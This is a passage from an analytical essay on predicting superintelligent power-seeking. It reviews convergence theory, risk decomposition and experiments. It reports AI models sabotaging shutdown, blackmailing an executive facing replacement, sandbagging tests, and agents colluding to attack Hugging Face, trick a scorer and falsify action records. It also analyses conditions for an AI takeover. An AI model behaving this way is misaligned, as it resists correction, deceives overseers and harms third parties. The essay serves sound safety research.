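Gallow therefore doubts that these biases make a superintelligence likely to eliminate humanity. Humans might threaten its desires, but a world without them might give it fewer decisions to make. A plan to eliminate them would also leave a lot to chance, because it would depend on how they responded. In a discussion of a draft of his paper, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger when they conflicted. He also points out that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

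Gallow's results depend heavily on the assumption that the scores of different worlds are unrelated. Most agents we can imagine value similar worlds similarly. A paperclip maximiser, for example, likes a world with a million paperclips nearly as much as a world with a million and one. If ten worlds contain different numbers of paperclips, and their scores are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that the agent always prefers the world with more paperclips is 1 in 3,628,800. So Gallow's method makes the kind of goals Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind extremely rare.

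Gallow answers criticism of his distribution by asking which one we should use instead. That is a fair question, because an agent that always wants more of something is much more likely to want resources than an agent with unrelated desires. But to say that training will produce the first kind of agent is to make a claim about its motivation. Gallow assumes random desires only to see what would follow, and doubts that a trained system would have them.

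### Tarsney's definition of power

Tarsney wrote partly in response to Gallow and to the 2024 version of Thorstad's paper. He thinks they overlook something true about power, and he tries to state it without assuming that the values of different outcomes are independent.

In Tarsney's model, an agent makes a series of choices that lead to *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each final outcome. A situation gives the agent more power if it lets the agent choose from a wider range of lotteries. He defines "wider" precisely in four ways, and works out how an agent with random goals would choose between a situation that gives it more power and one that gives it less.

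| What the more powerful situation offers | How often an agent with random goals chooses it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery in the other situation, and some others | More than half the time |
| A range that extends beyond the other in every direction | Practically always |
| Every lottery in the other situation after we swap the names of some outcomes, and some others | At least half the time |
| A range that extends beyond the other in every direction after we swap the names | More than half the time |

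Tarsney calls a kind of power *weakly convergent* if the agent is at least as likely to choose it as not, *strictly convergent* if it is more likely to choose it than not, and *absolutely convergent* if it is practically certain to choose it. More money or computing power might extend, in every direction, the range of outcomes the agent can bring about, because it could help with whatever the agent wanted. Survival usually widens this range too, because a destroyed agent can no longer affect anything. A surviving agent could get roughly the same result by doing nothing, and could also do other things.

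These results also imply that an agent may accept some risk to gain power. Suppose an agent expects a value of 0.6 in its present situation, 0.7 in a more powerful one, and 0 if it tries to reach the more powerful one and fails. It will accept a risk of failure of up to about 14%. If the more powerful situation is worth only 0.61, it will accept a risk of less than 2%. Tarsney's results imply that an agent will accept some risk if the new situation extends its range in every direction, but we can't tell how much without knowing what the agent wants.

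A further problem is that most real choices involve trade-offs, so it can be unclear which option gives an agent more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one of them, with an equal chance of each of the others. Option B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, with an equal chance of each of the rest.

Which option is worth more depends on the agent. If it hates one outcome and gives every other outcome a value of 1, option A is worth 1 and option B about 0.92. If it loves one outcome and gives every other outcome a value of 0, option A is worth about 0.11 and option B 0.25. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict, in every such case, which option a random agent is more likely to choose. To predict that, we would need to know something about how the agent got its goals.

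### When absolute power is within reach

Tarsney thinks prediction becomes easier if an agent has a good chance of getting *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power would let the agent have whatever it likes best. The agent would no longer face the trade-off between options A and B, because it could avoid the outcome it hates and choose the one it loves. Nearly absolute power would be only slightly less attractive.

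This exception matters a great deal for superintelligence, because a system that far outperformed everyone else might have a real chance of controlling the world, which few people could hope to do. Suppose a successful takeover would give the system its favourite outcome, worth 1, while a failed takeover is worth 0 and leaving humans in control is worth *u*. It attempts a takeover when its chance of success is greater than *u*. If *u* is 0.95, it won't try with a 90% chance of success, but it will with a 99% chance. Greater capability can therefore change what an agent does even if its goals stay the same.

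Even so, a superintelligence might not try to take over. It might have rivals of similar ability, in which case none of them could expect anything close to absolute power. Tarsney thinks convergence may be of little use for predicting what agents would do in such a world, where seeking power is risky and can mean giving up other things they want, such as a quiet private life.

The system might also care about how it gets what it wants. Suppose its favourite outcome is one in which people flourish and never lose control of their future. It can't bring this about by taking control from them, however powerful it becomes. If the best outcome after a takeover is worth 0.4 to it and leaving humans in control is worth 0.8, it won't attempt one even if success is certain. Tarsney acknowledges that absolute power may be impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough. Gallow allows an agent to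 care about how it gets its results, which is one reason he finds less convergence.

Tarsney suggests that an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it, so the two possibilities roughly cancel out, and the agent might still be more likely than not to choose power. This seems reasonable under complete ignorance, but developers can train a real system to avoid seeking power. A forecaster then needs to know whether the training worked and whether the aversion is strong enough to outweigh a very large gain.

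One agent can also gain power without others losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but would each give way if any of the others asked for something different. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. To predict that a powerful AI would disempower humans, we therefore need to know how its goals differ from theirs.

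### Incentives and predictions

We don't need an exact prediction to have reason to worry. As Tarsney remarks, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough. But his results don't establish that the chance for a real system is 50%, since he doesn't claim that its goals would be random. He thinks the most interesting number would be the probability that an agent seeks power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off. Nobody can calculate this without choosing a distribution of goals and specifying how much worse off a failed attempt would leave the agent.

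Others try to avoid choosing a distribution. In *The Veto Variable*, a single-author preprint revised with the help of AI models, Clark (2026) argues that an AI with a settled goal has an incentive to weaken human oversight if that oversight might interrupt its pursuit of the goal. But Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to predict what the AI will do. For example, the agent with weighted goals has some incentive to seize control whether the gain is 10 units or 10,000, but with a *w* of 0.10 it does so only when the gain is 10,000.

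It is also not entirely clear what it means for power to promote a goal, and Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of this. One natural idea is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but we then have to say more likely than what. Stealing a data centre might make a project more likely to succeed than doing nothing would, but less likely than asking the owners for help would. An agent will compare the theft with its best alternative, so comparing it only with doing nothing can exaggerate the incentive to steal.

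### What the forecaster still has to supply

Thorstad concludes that we can't forecast catastrophe while assuming almost nothing about an AI's nature and motives. He calls this "nothing from nothing" and presents his criticisms as extending Gallow's. To support such a forecast, a forecaster may need to say how the system is built, how it learns values and what its training was like. Thorstad's criticism is strongest against arguments that are supposed to work without these details. Someone who gives evidence that training produces agents with nearly unlimited appetites and little concern for people has supplied what he asks for.

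Researchers could look for this evidence in simulated tasks by offering a system access it isn't supposed to use, and varying how much the access would help and how much harm it would do. If the system starts taking the access once the benefit is large enough, the point at which it switches is some evidence of how it weighs the benefit against the harm. If it refuses however large the benefit gets, it may have a firm rule against taking unauthorised power, or it may not care about getting more than the task requires.

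A system could pass such tests and still be dangerous. In the example with weighted goals, an agent with a *w* of 0.01 leaves humans in control until the gain is greater than 9,900. Researchers who tested it with gains of up to 1,000 would see it leave humans in control every time. A superintelligence might have far more to gain from taking over the world than any system gains in a test, so researchers would also need to know why the system refused.

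## Whether the behaviour of today's systems reveals their motives

When a system refuses to take power in a test, researchers have to infer its motive from what they can observe. This is hard because different motives can produce the same behaviour on every ordinary input, as with the coin-collecting agent.

Bayes' rule shows when an observation helps. If *b* is a behaviour and *m₁* and *m₂* are two possible motives, then

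P(*m₁* | *b*) / P(*m₂* | *b*) = (P(*m₁*) / P(*m₂*)) · (P(*b* | *m₁*) / P(*b* | *m₂*)).

Suppose one assistant cares about its users and another only wants high ratings. If both answer politely 99% of the time, we learn nothing from a million polite answers about which one we have. But if, in some rare situation, the first admits a mistake 90% of the time and the second only 30%, a single admission there triples the odds that we have the first. Researchers therefore try to create situations in which the candidate motives would lead to different behaviour. However, an artificial situation can also confuse a system or make it suspect a test, which adds other possible explanations for its behaviour.

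### The shutdown dispute

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave AI models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade told it in advance to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. This looked like evidence that o3 had some drive to survive.

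In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Neel Nanda and their team suggest ambiguous instructions as a simpler cause. The user had asked the model to solve the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop it from finishing them, without making clear which mattered more. The team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions.

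| What the researchers told the model | How often it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

When the team gave o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini the clarified instructions, neither tried to avoid shutdown in tests of 500 runs. We can't compare the percentages in the table directly with Palisade's, because Palisade counted successful sabotage, while Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around first and then complied.

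The team also read Gemini's written reasoning. Whenever the model failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those cases, it also wrote about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

Palisade had meanwhile tried its own clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording in its own environment, where that wording worked less well than Google DeepMind's. The exact wording therefore matters a great deal, which makes it hard to detect a mild preference for survival in this environment. Google DeepMind accepts that such a preference may exist.

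The last row of the table is the most informative about motives. An AI that wanted to survive for its own sake would have as much reason to resist shutdown after finishing the problems as before, whereas one that wanted to stay on only to finish them would have no reason to resist afterwards. Gemini complied every time, which is good evidence against a strong final goal of survival, unless the model thought the shutdown wasn't real. But Bostrom never assumed such a goal, and his argument also implies that an agent will have a reason to stay on until its task is done, but not afterwards.

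A commenter on the post made a similar objection. He thought Gemini had probably recognised that staying on would help with its task, but cared more about following an explicit instruction. In that case developers can fix this problem with a clear instruction, but they can't list every harmful action that might help with some task. He expected this kind of reasoning to become more influential as developers train AIs on longer projects.

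One of the researchers replied that a system might resist shutdown because shutdown would interrupt the specific task it has been given, or because training has made it preserve itself whenever it gets the choice. He thought the first reason was enough to explain the results. The commenter answered that the first reason was the one that worried him, since a system that thought harder would see that staying on helps with many more tasks.

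Google DeepMind's experiment gives a fairly clear answer about Gemini's supposed survival drive, but it doesn't settle the commenter's question. The model may have resisted because its instructions were unclear, or because it was weighing the instruction against the task. Both explanations predict that it will comply once the instruction clearly takes priority. To separate them, researchers could keep that priority clear and make finishing the task more and more valuable. The model should keep complying if unclear instructions were the whole cause, but it might at some point resist again if it was weighing the instruction against the task.

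A rate of 100% in 1,000 runs is also compatible, by the usual statistical rule of thumb, with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its instructions would work in every environment.

### Blackmail with and without a conflict

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) also varied models' reasons for misbehaving. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

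Lynch and colleagues then tested what had caused this. None of the models misbehaved in a control version where the model's goal didn't conflict with the company's plans and nobody threatened to replace it. In other versions, either a goal conflict or a threat to the model was enough on its own to make at least some models behave harmfully. The models were therefore responding to the situation, not just misusing any embarrassing information they came across.

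We can't tell from the control why the threat had this effect. The model's goal gives it little reason to resist if the company still shares that goal, because a more capable successor should serve it at least as well. The model may have wanted to survive, or it may have continued the story the way it expected, with a threatened AI fighting back, as we would expect under the persona selection model.

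When the team asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. Claude may behave worse when it thinks it isn't being tested. But the researchers didn't control what the model believed in each run, so some other difference between the runs may have affected both the belief and the blackmail. Anthropic had also deliberately left the models few other ways to achieve their goals, and it reported no such behaviour in real use.

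### The comparison with ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticise research of this kind and compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. In a famous anecdote from that period, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. A single example can't show whether she invented a name for the swan or signed about the water and then about the bird.

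Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in research on AI scheming. A disturbing transcript shows that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is or what caused it. They also complain that many studies lack a control condition or a clear hypothesis to test. They object to mental words such as "pretends" and "wants", which can make an interpretation sound like an observation. They want better evidence about the risk, but don't conclude that it is imaginary.

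*Agentic Misalignment* does reasonably well on the first two points, because it reports rates over many runs and includes a control. It does less well on the third, because it attributes motives to the models that the experiments don't fully establish. Words like "wants" can still be useful if they lead to predictions that could turn out wrong. If Gemini wants to finish its task, it should stop resisting once the task is done, whereas if it wants to survive, it should keep resisting. Researchers can test which prediction is right without first deciding whether an AI can literally want anything.

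UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* describes two criticisms of tests in which models act against their operators' intentions. The first is that researchers search for bad behaviour deliberately, so its frequency in ordinary use remains unclear. The second is that seemingly bad behaviour often has a harmless explanation. Another set of experiments illustrates the first criticism, since instructions that researchers wrote to encourage scheming could produce it at high rates, but instructions from real products rarely did.

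### Changing the situation to find the motive

Drawing on their experience of building more than 20 tests, Gerson and Aditya recommend in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* using situations in which the model's behaviour is surprising and could have several causes. The user's intentions should be clear, nothing in the situation should suggest the bad behaviour, and the set-up should be realistic.

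In one experiment on *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing badly, researchers gave models an arithmetic test and a document stating that the developers would not deploy any model that scored above 50%, and would make it unlearn some of its abilities. DeepSeek R1 could score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs. OpenAI's o3 did so in 31.6%. The models appeared to be protecting themselves.

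R1's written reasoning suggested a different explanation. R1 had been told that only models with low scores on the test would be deployed, and it inferred that the user wanted a low score. When Gerson and Aditya reworded the materials, the rate of low scores fell to 4.2% for R1 and 0% for o3. They concluded that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the behaviour.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because the new wording changed more than one thing. It moved the rule about scores into a change log, with a note that the developers had hidden the rule so that models wouldn't see it during the test. This may have clarified what the user wanted, but may also have led the models to pay less attention to the rule. If so, the rate would have fallen even for a model that cared about being deployed. The researchers were also less confident about o3 because they couldn't read the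 model's full reasoning, and one of them later regretted stating the conclusion about o3 so strongly.

*Why did my model do that?*, a related essay, reports that changing the prompt was by far the researchers' best way to check an explanation, but that it can be hard to know what a given edit has changed. Since researchers usually can't look up the true motive, the essay recommends checking whether several independent methods agree. *Model Incrimination* applies a two-step procedure to six test environments. The first step is to search for possible explanations, because a worrying action can come from confusion as well as from bad intent.

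Researchers can also ask a model about its motives, but its answer may depend on how they ask. In one game, the model Kimi K2 Thinking was supposed to guess a secret number but could read it in a file. When researchers asked about its conduct in the same conversation, it called reading the file legitimate 80% of the time. When they showed it the whole record as if another system had played the game, it never called this legitimate. A commenter on *Why did my model do that?* took this as a sign that there may be no fixed motive to discover, because the model reasons differently in different contexts. The result could also mean only that models are poor judges of their own conduct. In either case, a forecaster shouldn't take a model's account of its motives at face value.

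Gerson and Aditya report that today's models generally behave in these worrying ways consistently only when the situation is somewhat contrived. The exceptions they mention are deception and exploiting flaws in the scoring, which models show in realistic programming work. The largest known case of AI agents trying to cheat a scorer began in a hacking test, but it harmed a real company.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

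In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

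Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly seeking information about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it, rather than trying to steal the answers to the test. The technology newsletter Platformer wrote that it had misunderstood the attack until the inquiry.

The agents' situation supports this conclusion. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and were already confident of this. They had worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. Learning about the scorer might have helped them solve that problem, but stealing more answers would not.

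The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not included such a check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had. A forecaster who knew only that the agents wanted a passing score would probably have predicted that they would do that. To predict the attack, the forecaster would also have needed to know what the agents believed about the scorer.

Wijk and colleagues also had AI systems classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining. These agents had all joined during the busiest hour, and each could have several reasons.

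| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' work | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in the hope of finding something useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the classifier had to name one main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that it was often hard to tell these two reasons apart, and that they didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. The AI systems doing the analysis made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had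 misled them.

At least 7% of the transcripts contained small experiments in which agents had falsified the record of their actions. The agents showed little interest in falsifying their written reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. This makes the reasoning somewhat better evidence of their motives. The finding about the scorer is fairly convincing because it fits the reasoning and the agents' situation, but the exact percentages are much less reliable.

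A reader of Cotra's personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence, suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information were useful ways to do that. This explains a lot, but not why some agents risked their own task to get information for others. Some of them already thought they would fail, so they had little to lose. Others left scripts to report on the scorer after the agents had submitted their work and stopped running, when the information could no longer help them. One of these agents described this as altruistic.

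An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. A habit of helping other agents could have carried over to a situation where nobody wanted it. That would fit Turner's account of training better than the idea that the agents only wanted reward.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this manipulation. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. In all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

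The inquiry's agreed scope did not include how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, both of which a forecaster would want to know. The investigators also couldn't run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, so they could read what it had done but couldn't change its situation and try again, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini.

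### Predicting goals from training

Explaining behaviour afterwards is easier than predicting it. The coin-collecting agent comes from a 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues, who also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it mostly went to the gem. In the same year, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and lost reward. These experiments showed that goal misgeneralisation happens, but they didn't give a general way to predict which goal an agent would pursue.

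In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find an object in a small maze, such as a red cross or a black ring. The 12 possible objects combined three colours with four shapes. Some agents trained on one object, and others trained on one and then on another. For some agents, the mazes also contained a distracting object. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a larger set of 24, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

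They first checked whether the agents had consistent preferences at all. They gave each object A a score *s*(A) for each agent and assumed that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))).

For agents trained without distractors, scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the other pairs. So these agents' preferences were fairly consistent, although they had never had to choose between two objects during training.

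Shape usually affected the agents' preferences more than colour did. What an agent learned to value in its first stage of training still influenced it after the second. If the goals in the two stages shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young predict such preferences with a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It represents an agent's values with ten numbers *w*, one for each colour and shape. If the list *φ* records which features an object has, the object's value is

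*v* = *φ* · *Sw*.

The matrix *S* describes how quickly the network learns to value each feature, and how far learning about one feature affects another. The method then simulates training on these ten numbers, without running the network itself. If a stage of training continues for long enough, its effect is approximately

*w*(new) = *w* + ((1/τ − *v*) / ‖*Sᵀφ*‖²) · *Sᵀφ*,

where *φ* and *v* now belong to the goal object. This means that training raises the goal's value to a fixed level, 1/τ, and divides the increase among its features.

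Suppose that this level is 4, all features are equally easy to learn, and learning one doesn't affect the others. An agent that starts with no values and trains on a red cross will value red at 2 and crosses at 2. If it then trains on a red ring, the ring already has a value of 2 because it is red. The second stage adds the missing 2, half to red and half to rings. The agent now values red at 3, crosses at 2 and rings at 1. In a maze with a blue cross and a blue ring, it will choose the cross about 73% of the times it reaches either one, even though it trained on rings most recently. If the two stages had come in the opposite order, it would prefer the ring.

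The method had a lower prediction error than every alternative Brown and Young tried, including one that looked only at the last stage of training. It used a single set of 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents, whose networks had 4.8 million parameters each. When they fitted those numbers only to agents with one stage of training, the method also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order probably explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

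This is good evidence that a simple model of motivation can predict behaviour in new situations, at least in this maze. But Brown and Young used one type of network and one training method, and trained each agent only once. Their agents mostly went by shape, whereas the yellow-line agent had gone by colour, so a forecaster can't assume even this preference will carry over from one maze to another. Brown and Young also knew in advance that colour and shape were the features to consider. For a language model, researchers would first have to find out which features of a situation its motives respond to.

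### A science of motivations

In 2026, a group of researchers proposed studying this more systematically in language models. They accept that a persona can explain much of what a model does, but also want to know how the persona's motives fit together. They distinguish what a model does, what it is trying to do in a particular episode, and the more lasting drives, values and priorities behind it. To predict what a model will do when two of its values conflict, such as helpfulness and avoiding harm, they want to know which one the model will compromise, and under what pressure.

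Developers sometimes train a model on a *constitution*, a written set of values and priorities for it to follow. The researchers suggest working backwards from a model's behaviour, explanations and internal activity to the priorities it actually follows. They could then predict how the model would resolve a new conflict and check the prediction.

Under the proposal, researchers would collect two kinds of evidence beyond ordinary behaviour. The first comes from interventions, which change the situation so that competing explanations lead to different predictions. The second comes from inside the model and might reveal a difference between two systems that behave alike. Each could help with a weakness of the other. Researchers might find an internal signal that becomes active when a model sandbags, but they would have to alter the signal to learn whether it causes the sandbagging. If they only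 reworded the prompt, as Gerson and Aditya did, internal signals might help show whether the new wording had changed the model's understanding of the user or its attention to the consequences.

The researchers acknowledge that current models of AI priorities don't include this internal or causal evidence, which limits how well they predict behaviour in new contexts. They also suspect that words like "drive" and "value" may not describe an AI's motives accurately. An AI might flatter users because of a complicated mixture of seeking approval, following instructions and being unsure, and calling it "sycophantic" would leave out what we need to predict when it will stop.

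### From these systems to a superintelligence

The Hugging Face attack shows that an AI can recognise that an action is wrong and do it anyway, a possibility Häggström had argued for using an imaginary Go player. We therefore can't rely on a superintelligence's understanding of ethics to keep it from doing harm. But other systems may give their ethical judgements more weight than the agents in the attack did, so we can't predict from this attack how a superintelligence would behave.

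The reasoning that Gemini wrote down also doesn't depend on anything specific to Gemini, and Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to recognise such reasons more easily. But Gemini's willingness to comply when the instructions were clear may not carry over to a superintelligence, because it came from Gemini's training, and a superintelligence's training may be very different.

Of the findings from today's systems, the measured rates are the least likely to hold for a superintelligence. In one set of experiments on scheming, removing a single tool lowered the rate from 59% to 7%, and closer oversight sometimes raised it. If such small changes have such large effects on today's models, we can't use their rates to estimate how often a superintelligence would scheme with different tools and oversight. A superintelligence would probably also be better at recognising tests, so we could infer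 less from its behaviour in them about what it does elsewhere.

Much of the best evidence about motives in these cases came from reasoning that the systems had written down. If future systems write down less of their reasoning, or learn to tailor what they write to the people reading it, researchers will lose this evidence and depend more on interventions and on methods for looking inside the network.

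Brown and Young trained hundreds of maze agents and compared them, but nobody can do that with superintelligences. Researchers could instead use the training and behaviour of several generations of language models to predict what the next one will do in unfamiliar conflicts, and publish the predictions before testing that model. If these predictions stayed accurate through large gains in capability and major changes in training, researchers would have some reason to trust the method one generation further ahead, which they would not have if it had only explained past behaviour.

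## How strongly to state a prediction when the model is incomplete

Governments and companies have to make decisions about superintelligence before anyone has a long record of successful predictions about AI motives. Until that record exists, forecasts of what a superintelligence would do will rest on incomplete models of its motivation. Forecasters can allow for the gaps by choosing how strongly to word their forecasts.

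### Allowing for a flawed argument

When a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a hidden flaw in the argument may be far more likely than one in a billion. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) · P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) · P(not *A*).

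In one example, a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. The report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

We can use the same formula for an argument that a superintelligence would permanently disempower humanity. Suppose, for illustration, that disempowerment has a 90% chance if the argument is sound, that the argument has a 40% chance of being sound, and that disempowerment has a 5% chance if it isn't. Then

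P(*X*) = 0.9 · 0.4 + 0.05 · 0.6 = 0.39.

The 5% is the hardest of these numbers to justify because it has to cover everything the argument left out. For instance, even if the argument about useful means fails, an AI might seize power because it has picked up the personality of a fictional mastermind. If the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 30% instead of 5%, P(*X*) could range from about 37% to 54%, and the forecaster should report that range.

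Suppose a critic refutes the argument completely. P(*A*) falls to zero, and the chance of disempowerment falls to somewhere between 1% and 30%. The critic has removed one reason to expect disempowerment but hasn't shown that the risk is close to zero. A conclusion can survive a flaw in the argument for it, as happened with the safety case for a particle accelerator in the United States. Nobody noticed a gap in that case during the accelerator's first five years of operation. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected it, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

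Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1% or less for scheming is too low by this test. Suppose scheming would have a 50% chance if the counting argument were sound. Someone who is 99% sure of having refuted that argument should still give scheming at least a 0.5% chance, which is five times Belrose and Pope's figure.

Very confident predictions of disaster face the same difficulty. If the chance of disempowerment is 99% when an argument is sound and 30% when it isn't, a forecaster has to be about 94% sure the argument is sound to put the overall chance at 95%. Few arguments about the motives of a machine that hasn't been built deserve that much confidence.

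Arguments about a superintelligence's motives are insecure enough that doubts about them can substantially change even a moderate estimate. If an argument puts the probability of an outcome at 10% but has only a 40% chance of being sound, and the probability is 30% if the argument is unsound, the overall estimate is 22%. Ord and colleagues say that doubts about an argument matter little when its estimate is moderate, perhaps changing 10% to 10.001%, which is true when the argument is almost certainly sound.

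### Where the flaw might be

Ord and colleagues estimate P(*A*) by looking separately at an argument's background theory, the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and the calculations. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

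Turner and colleagues' theorem about power is most open to doubt when a forecaster applies it to a trained AI. Other mathematicians can check the proof, so the calculation is very probably right. But the forecaster has to model the AI as an optimal agent and assume that training doesn't strongly favour goals that would make it accept shutdown. Suppose the theory has an 80% chance of being adequate, the model has a 50% chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the calculation has a 99% chance of being correct. The argument then has about a 40% chance of being sound. Better evidence about how training produces goals could change that estimate far more than complete certainty about the proof, which would raise it by less than one percentage point.

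A model can be good enough for one prediction but not for another. Engineers use Newtonian mechanics for many purposes, though it fails for electrons in atoms. Likewise, treating an AI as an expected-utility maximiser may be good enough to predict that it will work around an obstacle to its task, but not that it will take every resource it can reach.

A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it could be right when the first is wrong. Physicists argued that any tiny black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate. In case that theory was wrong, they also argued that if tiny black holes didn't evaporate and could destroy the Earth quickly, natural ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

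A forecaster might support a prediction about an AI with two arguments, one from convergence and one from training. If each has a 60% chance of being flawed, independently of the other, the chance that both are flawed is 36%. But both may assume that the AI will have goals that last across situations. If that assumption has a 30% chance of being false, and the arguments are otherwise independent, the chance that both are flawed rises to about 43%, even though each argument's total chance of being flawed is still 60%. Forecasters should check what their arguments have in common before counting them as separate support.

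### Stating the premises separately

Two people can give very different probabilities of catastrophe without knowing what they disagree about. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) splits the forecast into six premises, which makes the source of such a disagreement easier to find. He considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion. He estimates the probability that each premise will be true by 2070, given that the earlier ones are true.

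| Premise | Probability | A reason for doubt or concern |
|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | This depends on how fast AI progresses |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | More specialised systems might do the same work |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking might go a long way |
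| Some deployed systems will seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Earlier incidents might lead people to act in time |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | People might contain even very costly failures |
| Losing power in this way will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future anyway |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises exactly, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The 5% figure is therefore a rough summary of his opinions in 2021.

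The separate estimates are more informative than their product. The first premise is about whether anyone can build these systems, so a forecaster asking what they would do once they can be built can leave it out. Carlsmith's remaining estimates multiply to about 8%. The third premise depends heavily on motivation. If a better account of training raised its probability from 40% to 80%, and nothing else changed, his original 5% would become about 10%.

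Carlsmith, like Thorstad, distinguishes seeking power from disempowering everyone. He adds that developers might remove an AI's tendency to harm people directly but leave it willing to seek power by other means. Such a system might steal money or lobby politicians but refuse to build weapons. Anyone predicting that an AI will seek power should therefore say which means it is likely to use.

### Soares's objection

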